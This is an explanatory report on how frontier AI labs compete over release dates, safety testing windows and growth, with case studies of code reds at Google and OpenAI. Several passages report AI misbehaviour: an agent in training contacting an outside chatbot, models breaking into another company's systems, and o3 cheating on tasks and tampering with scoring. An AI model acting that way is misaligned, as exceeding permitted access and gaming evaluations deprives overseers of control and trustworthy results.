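# Competition among frontier AI labs: release decisions, development cycle time and organisational growth

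## What frontier labs compete over and how a model reaches release

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Developing one costs billions of dollars, so few companies try. Each lab watches the others as it decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it.

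### The labs and what they want

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI (founded by Elon Musk as xAI and now owned by SpaceX) have plenty of money but weaker models. In spring 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, listed these five as the only companies able to pay for a cutting-edge model, and judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting their money's worth. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They were then commonly thought to be three to six months behind, but Second Thoughts estimated the gap at closer to eight months because Chinese models tended to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

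The leading lab keeps changing. Axios, in *AI's endless game of thrones*, described OpenAI as the leader until the autumn of 2025, then Google, then Anthropic by the spring of 2026, with OpenAI closing in again a few weeks later. Business customers have adapted, and several told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. A lab can therefore gain business almost as soon as it releases a better model, and lose it just as quickly if a release is late. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', though he also mentioned seasonal effects.

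Computing power is scarcer than customers, and rival labs supply it to each other. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, listed $111 billion of Anthropic's planned spending as going to Google's cloud business. xAI could not make use of its first giant data centre, so it handed it to Anthropic. A lab can therefore gain from a rival's success in one market while losing to it in another.

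Labs also compete for investors, because they need money to buy chips. Days before it filed to go public in June 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. City AM, in *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, noted that this valuation was above OpenAI's last reported figure. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), whichever company went public first would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple with a package of over $200 million. Staff also care about their tools, and several Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude for Google's own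 coding tools.

Labs also want influence over the rules. OpenAI publishes detailed proposals for governments. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it calls for harmonised transparency requirements and for public bodies that test models before release. Bad relations with a government can hurt a lab's business. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

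### From pretraining to release

A model begins with pretraining, in which the lab runs a vast body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Before it starts, researchers test ideas for better data or a better design in many small experiments. The research cycle is the time from an idea for improving models, through experiment, to a decision on the result. Research leads make most of these decisions, but top leadership usually decides whether to give one run a large share of the lab's chips. More chips shorten the research cycle, and AI may too. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. The large run is harder to speed up, except by stopping it early or training a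 smaller model.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This training has no natural end, so a lab in a hurry can do less of it. Second Thoughts relayed speculation that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-5.5 without much polish and left room for a quick successor. Safety reviews can also apply during this phase. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

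The deployment lag is the time between a lab first having a usable version of a model and releasing it to the public. Outsiders can rarely measure this lag because labs tend to develop models in secret and announce them at launch, as the evaluation group METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

Staff normally get a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The model works in an isolated environment during research, but once it is deployed internally it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

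A lab can shorten or skip this period, but it would lose information by doing so. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited staff use in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

Safety evaluation overlaps with the other steps toward release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model first goes through automated tests that can help rule out a dangerous level of capability but cannot establish that the model has reached one. OpenAI uses slower evidence to establish that, including tests by experts who try to make the model misbehave and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.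 A deadline threatens the slower evidence because expert testing, unlike automated testing, cannot be done overnight. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. It matters most for outsiders, who start late and depend on the lab for access. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input, although the company reports that its most capable models do undergo third-party tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR, have also carried out assessments from inside the company since November 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and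 to approve the choice of reviewers.

Labs often release a model in stages, first to vetted users and later to the public. They can adjust the size of the first group and the wait before the next. Test results can lengthen the wait. For example, OpenAI's conclusion that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules triggered stronger safeguards, which the company set out in *Path to Astra*. A shortage of chips to serve the model can also lengthen the wait, for reasons unrelated to safety. The release interval is the time between two successive public releases, by one lab or by the whole industry. It can also affect safety reporting. OpenAI checks every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, but its framework lets it skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

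Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares, the trust elects a majority of the board, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters once the company is public. These voting rights determine who controls Anthropic, but they give little indication of who decides day to day whether a worrying test result should delay a launch.

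Decision time is how long a lab takes to settle a question after someone inside it raises one. One incident gives a rare measurement. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but most of the delay in September came from people, before any such order.

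### Five durations that need not move together

A lab can be "speeding up" by one measure and slowing down by another. In an invented example, a lab released Larch 1 on 12 January and Larch 2 on 13 April. It had a usable Larch 2 by 2 February and gave it to evaluators on 16 March. It had a usable Larch 3 by 9 March, gave it to evaluators on 18 May and released it on 1 June. The gap between releases fell from 13 weeks to 7, but the time from usable model to release rose from 10 weeks to 12. Evaluators received Larch 3 two weeks before release, compared with four weeks for Larch 2.

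| Duration | Larch 2 | Larch 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cycle, typical experiment | 10 days | 6 days | shorter |
| Decision time, whether to launch with a known flaw | 2 days | 9 days | longer |
| Testing window | 28 days | 14 days | shorter |
| Deployment lag | 70 days | 84 days | longer |
| Release interval, since the previous Larch | 91 days | 49 days | shorter |

Larch 3 spent two weeks longer inside the company than Larch 2 did, but the interval between releases shrank because the lab was working on two models at once. An outsider, who sees only the last row, would wrongly conclude that the lab had nearly doubled its speed. Evaluators had half as much time as before, so the extra weeks might have gone to staff use or waiting for chips. A later section uses data to examine whether real release dates indicate anything about a lab's strength.

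### Why each lab is tempted to hurry

Suppose two labs share a market worth 12. If both take care over safety, or both hurry, they split it and get 6 each. If only one hurries, it takes 3 from the other, so the split is 9 to 3. Hurrying also creates a risk of disaster, and a disaster would hurt both labs, through lost public trust, harsh regulation or direct damage. Say that each lab that hurries adds an expected cost of 2 to *both*. The payoffs are then:

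| | Lab B takes care | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes care** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **Lab A hurries** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 7 by hurrying and 6 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A therefore does better by hurrying in either case. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2, though each would get 6 if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem of this kind, in a passage that Felstead quotes.

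A lab gains by hurrying whenever the business it takes from its rival (here 3) exceeds the harm it expects to do to itself (here 2). If that harm were 4, the dilemma would disappear, because a lab would do worse by hurrying than by taking care whatever its rival did: 5 rather than 6 if the rival took care, and −2 rather than −1 if the rival hurried. Customers who punished careless labs would have a similar effect by reducing the business a lab could take by hurrying. The table also holds the size of the market fixed. If early release created more than 4 in new value for each lab, the labs, at least, would do better if both hurried than if both took care.

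It also assumes that the labs choose only once, care only about their own payoffs, and cannot make a binding deal. Real labs compete again every few months, so each could retaliate at the next launch if its rival rushed, and that threat might keep both careful. But each would need to know how carefully the other had tested, which is much harder to observe than a release date. Competition law is an obstacle to binding deals. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter labs from cooperating on safety, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will not slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the industry, which fits the table fairly well. Economists have also modelled such races with more players and with uncertainty about who is ahead.

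### What the evidence can bear

Company documents are the most plentiful evidence about how labs decide, but they need careful reading. Safety frameworks, which are labs' published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, vary in how much they commit labs to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria. A share prospectus is more reliable on facts such as spending, because false statements in it carry legal penalties. But it is also a sales document, with a long list of warnings that protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

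Leaked memos come closer to what leaders tell their own staff, but a chief executive writing to thousands of employees is often trying to motivate them and may expect the memo to leak. Former employees know how decisions felt from their own positions, though some left angry. Release dates are exact, but they mark the end of a process that outsiders didn't see. Formal models show what would follow if their assumptions held. Experiments can isolate a cause, but the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums.

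It is hard to establish why a lab made a particular decision. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it wanted time to bring its monitoring and security up to standard. That may well be true, but the pause came a month after its models had broken into another company's systems, when OpenAI also had repairs to make and a reputation to protect. Any of these reasons could have led to the same pause. A company with several reasons for a decision will tend to publish the one that reflects best on it. It can also be convenient for a company to say that its rivals forced a launch it wanted anyway.

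Showing that competition caused a lab's decision requires knowing what the lab would have done without the rival, which nobody can observe directly. Helpful evidence includes documents written before the decision, accounts from people with no stake in it, and what the same lab did when no competitor was close.

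## How Google, then OpenAI, responded to rivals' launches

In December 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" in response to a chatbot from OpenAI, and three years later OpenAI declared one over a Google model. In a technology company, a code red means that leaders move people and computing power from other projects to one urgent problem.

Google and OpenAI each released something new after a rival's launch, but they might have done so anyway. A rival's launch can change a release's date, its content, or only the publicity around it. The best evidence that the date changed is a different date that the company had set before the rival's launch. A change in content is harder to show, because outsiders seldom know what a product contained a month before its release.

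| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's launch | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 |
| Internal order | by 22 December 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Next product announced | Bard, 6 February 2023 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 |
| First public access | 21 March 2023, by waiting list | 11 December 2025, paying users first |
| Days from rival's launch to public access | 111 | 23 |

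### Google after ChatGPT

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, when ChatGPT appeared, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. In December 2022, Grant and Metz explained in The New York Times why the company might be reluctant to replace its search engine with such a model. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advert. Chatbots also mixed fiction with fact and could produce hate speech, which might damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. OpenAI had no search business and much less of a reputation to protect.

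After ChatGPT launched, Google had more to lose by waiting. Grant and Metz reported, from a memo and an audio recording, that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release AI products until a conference in May 2023. Moving Trust and Safety staff could have weakened Google's checks, though some of them may have been checking the new products. Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings on AI, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. The Decoder relayed reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted generative AI in every major service with over a billion users within months.

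The first result was Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Google announced it a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In *Search War!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI linked the announcement to the code red and saw "hubris" in the contest. Google's first published demonstration, an advertisement, showed Bard stating that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in stock market value on the day the error became news. Google had hesitated over chatbots partly because they made this kind of mistake, and a quick search would have caught it. But only a small group of testers could use Bard at that point, so the error is better evidence that nobody checked the advertisement than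 that Google released the model too early.

Pichai has hinted at what Google would have done without ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said that when ChatGPT was released, Google's version still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. It is unclear whether he meant a few months after ChatGPT's release or a few months after Bard's. The first is roughly when Bard came out, so ChatGPT would hardly have changed the date. On the second reading, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by a few months. He was also speaking three years later, and had some reason to suggest that Google had not been far behind.

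Bard's design is slight further evidence that Google hurried. Google launched it on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and Pichai soon promised a more capable version. A company working to its own timetable might have waited for it. But Pichai presented the choice as caution, saying Google would be deliberate about connecting Bard to its best models.

Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* summarises the podcast interview in which he made these remarks. In the same interview he denied having issued a code red, but said that other people had probably sent emails declaring one, and confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly. His denial therefore concerned who had raised the alarm, and he did not dispute that staff had been reassigned.

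ChatGPT more clearly affected what Google built than when it released Bard. Before ChatGPT, Google had mostly used language models to improve its search results. Afterwards it offered chatbots and generated answers directly to ordinary users, and in 2023 it merged its two AI research groups. Some of the new products failed in public. In early 2024 Google's Gemini model generated pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazis, and that spring its search engine suggested glue as a pizza topping. Haste may explain these failures, but Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, trace the pictures to an attempt to make the model less likely to produce toxic images.

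### DeepSeek R1 and a release already on the calendar

OpenAI's reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek is easier to judge, because OpenAI had announced its plans beforehand. In December 2024 it unveiled o3-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), and said it could be released by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had finalised a version and would release it in about "a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*

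Three days later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed well, cost little to use and was free to download. Its popularity shook stock markets around the world on Monday 27 January. Late that day Altman called R1 "impressive" in a post on X and added, "We will pull up some releases." He also said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap (TweakTown, *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*). OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January.

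OpenAI maintained that o3-mini had kept to its original schedule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*. The company was right, since it had set the target in December and confirmed it three days before DeepSeek released R1. To anyone who had seen only the post and the launch, though, DeepSeek would have seemed to have pushed OpenAI to release the model. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches o3-mini, a Cost-Efficient Reasoning Model Rivaling DeepSeek* (2025) made the comparison in its headline, and a reader commented that it "took DeepSeek to get OpenAI to release this."

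Altman may have had other releases in mind, such as deep research, a research agent for ChatGPT users that OpenAI launched within days of o3-mini. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for deep research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came early.

R1 seems to have had more effect on how OpenAI packaged its models. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would follow R1 in showing users more of its models' reasoning steps, and interpreted free access to o3-mini as another response. A company can make changes like these within days, whereas a new model takes months. Pastor describes a question-and-answer session on Reddit in which Altman conceded that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and said it might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, the practice of letting others download and modify a model.

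In December 2025 Altman revealed that DeepSeek had also prompted a code red. Okemwa, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, quotes him saying that both DeepSeek and Gemini 3 had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's "product offering strategy". OpenAI could therefore declare an emergency over its products and still keep o3-mini on schedule.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

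Gemini 3 worried OpenAI partly because Google could distribute it widely. Google put the model into much of its product range on launch day, including search. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million by the autumn, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would "kill" OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. There were also rumours that several of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to beat earlier models, while Google credited pretraining for part of Gemini 3's improvement.

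Altman declared the code red in a memo on Monday 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. To make room for this, he delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for shopping and healthcare. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that he had not cancelled this work. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pause would also cover Sora, OpenAI's video app.

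These delays are the strongest evidence that the code red was more than publicity, since OpenAI is unlikely to have put off advertising income for that alone. It was spending heavily, hoped to raise another $100 billion, and planned to break even by 2030 partly through advertising.

Gemini 3 may not have been the only reason for the code red. One employee told Kahn and colleagues that staff had been getting "distracted" by other projects and that the order would help the company focus. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, described a code red as a way to decide what to deprioritise. A chief executive who already thinks a company is doing too much can use a rival's success to make cuts that staff would otherwise resist.

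OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, and accounts of its timing conflict. Tom Warren of The Verge had heard from people familiar with the plans that the model was ready and would come out on 9 December (relayed in Hall, *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*). He added that OpenAI had meant to launch it later in the month but brought it forward because of pressure from competitors (quoted in Windows Central, *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, 2025). Simo said that the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She also said that the company had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

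Kahn points out that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so OpenAI must have completed it before the code red and cannot have built it in response to the memo. Gemini 3 could still have affected the release date. Three weeks before the launch was 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out, so OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model and decided, on seeing Gemini 3, to release it sooner. If so, it probably decided by 1 December, since Altman told staff in the memo to expect a new reasoning model the following week.

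Simo's denial and Warren's report are compatible if the date moved before the code red began. Even if Warren was right, the change was small. The launch would have moved by 20 days if it had been planned for the last day of December, and by less than a week if planned for the middle of the month. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) mentions that some staff apparently wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further. That fits Warren's account, but employees often want more time even when there is no rival to respond to.

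The gaps between OpenAI's releases overstate how much it sped up. GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. But Simo told reporters that OpenAI works on several versions at once, so GPT-5.2 was already well under way when GPT-5.1 came out. GPT-5.1 also came out six days before Gemini 3, so Gemini 3 cannot explain why the 29-day interval began when it did.

OpenAI's statements about its rivals seem to depend on which audience it most needs to reassure. Simo denied that the company had rushed GPT-5.2 and said that the model was safer than earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) noted that OpenAI faced several lawsuits and much criticism for allegedly rushing models to market despite safety risks, and another suit arrived on the day of the launch, so the company had a reason to deny hurrying. In January, by contrast,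 Altman had gained by appearing to respond quickly to DeepSeek, because investors were worried that OpenAI had lost its lead.

The content of GPT-5.2 also suggests that OpenAI had settled most of the model's design before the code red. Altman's order was about ChatGPT and its everyday users, but *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented the model as one for "professional work and long-running agents" and emphasised spreadsheets, presentations and code.

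GPT-5.2 had a known weakness in its writing, which Altman later admitted OpenAI had "screwed up". He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing for another (Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI*). He thus attributed the weakness to a choice of priorities, which a company could make even without a deadline. A few more weeks might have let OpenAI improve the writing too, but his comments don't show that it would have used the time that way.

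OpenAI responded more clearly to Google on 16 December, when it launched an image generator. Google's Nano Banana Pro had filled social media with realistic pictures in late November, and Kahn and colleagues describe OpenAI's product as an attempt to match that excitement. OpenAI had probably started work on it before then, because four weeks at most is little time to train and test an image model from scratch. OpenAI had also promised an "adult mode" for ChatGPT for December but delayed it until early 2026 because it was still working on how to tell teenagers from adults.

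OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, after eight weeks and a second large product update. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected the company's figures less than he had feared, but he did not regret the reaction. Someone the company had briefed told Kahn and colleagues that Altman treats a new competitor like a pandemic, to be fought before it can spread. Under that policy, OpenAI will sometimes reorganise around a threat that turns out to be minor, because it acts before it can measure the damage.

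### Schedule changes in 2026

Altman expected more of these emergencies, "maybe twice a year for a long time", as PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reported. Competitive pressure on OpenAI continued. By spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue from business customers, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users, according to Axios. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around then. Second Thoughts relayed speculation that OpenAI had rushed the model out, which would make it the closest parallel to GPT-5.2. The evidence that GPT-5.2 was rushed is stronger, because it includes a reported earlier launch date and a leaked order, while the claim about GPT-5.5 is only speculation about how polished the model was.

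Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon and before anyone outside the company could use the new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, attributed the timing to Google's poor marketing and did not name a rival's launch as the cause. An early announcement can still help a company compete, because customers who expect a better model within weeks may delay switching to a rival. Google had also announced Bard six weeks before opening it to the public.

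In June 2026, the government caused OpenAI to change its release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that OpenAI would at first give the model only to a small group of partners because federal officials had asked it to, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. He added in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Competition may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to comply, since Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

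## How much time labs allow for safety testing

OpenAI worked on the safety of GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, some of the people testing its o3 model had less than a week. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the six months included changing the model as well as testing it, and OpenAI did not say how much of that time it spent on tests. OpenAI wrote that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Fortune (2023) described the same period as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) for safety and ease of use.

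### Testing windows since GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, but did not publish how long each of them had access to the model. Outside testers had access to GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release on 13 May, and continued testing until late June. OpenAI's own staff seem to have had much less time for some tests. The Washington Post reported that summer that the company had compressed its internal tests for dangerous capabilities into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

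In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models told the newspaper that they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). A tester of GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons. One person who knew how OpenAI was testing o3 told the Financial Times that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", according to Windows Central. This person attributed the faster release to demand for the model, which would put pressure on a lab even if it had no rivals.

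*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models before release, based on figures published by labs and evaluators. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the list quotes the original documents, and pages published by METR and OpenAI confirm several of the entries. The table below gives a selection. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a group that tests models for biological risks.

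| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published access or testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Various experts | about 10 weeks before launch |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days |
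| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing windows of about a week existed by September 2024, well before the Financial Times wrote about them. METR had more time with o3 than with GPT-4.5. It reported having three weeks with o3, while OpenAI reported 15 days, which is consistent if OpenAI counted working days. METR then had four weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. OpenAI had close rivals throughout, so competition alone can't explain these changes. The list also includes only cases with published figures, and the testers did different jobs, so it is a poor basis for inferring a trend.

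Four weeks is generous by the industry's standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside organisations have only rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that real windows are often much shorter.

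By July 2026 some testers were complaining again, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they could spend part of a short testing window waiting. The article does not name the labs or models.

Evaluators have reasons to hold back some complaints. Labs give them access voluntarily, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

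### What testers lose when time is short

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. In that time, evaluators can try existing tests and well-known ways of getting round a model's safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

When time is short, tests of a model's worst-case ability are among the first to suffer. A released model may refuse to discuss a dangerous pathogen even though it knows a great deal about it. To find out what it could do for someone who had removed the refusals, testers can fine-tune it on relevant examples and retest it. Gathering the data, training the model and checking that the training worked all take time. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it ran such tests and asked METR to review its method. METR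 (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out any better test that took a month to build. For models that customers reach only through a lab's servers, outsiders often lack permission to fine-tune at all, and more time would not remove that barrier.

Testing a model on long agent tasks takes more time than giving it a list of questions. METR gives a model programming and research jobs and estimates its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a job that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt. People then had to check 27 runs that an automatic monitor had flagged as possible cheating, and they found that 14 were. When METR examined failed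 runs, it also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The software around a model, known as a scaffold, affects what the model can do, so testers need time to try several. METR wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" using only simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop. It had received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, for a launch on 5 February.

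Repeat runs matter most for rare behaviour. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of all its task attempts. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is only 21% for 24 attempts and reaches 95% at about 300. The true rate also varies by task. When asked to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Testers who left out that task would have had a much better impression of the model.

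Testers in a hurry may never test the version that the public gets. METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of a two-week window can be usable:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early version, and on 7 November a later one.
- On 10 November it received OpenAI's answers to the most important questions it had sent five days earlier.
- On 11 November OpenAI told it that the version from 7 November was final.
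- On 12 November OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR collected the main results in the draft after the bug notice, which left it about two days. These delays came from unfinished work at OpenAI, and a later launch would have helped only if OpenAI had also finished the model sooner.

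The lab also needs time to act on what the testers find. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before the launch of GPT-5 and five days before the launch of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". A few days may be enough to tighten a filter or call off a launch, but they are hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. In practice, the lab must therefore either release the model with a patch or miss its launch date.

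### Safety documents that came after the model

Labs usually publish their test results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. A lab can save time before a launch by publishing the card afterwards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later. In between, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety, but considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. This explanation would be more convincing if Google had kept the model to a limited number of testers, but within days it had opened the model to free users of the Gemini app, a very large group.

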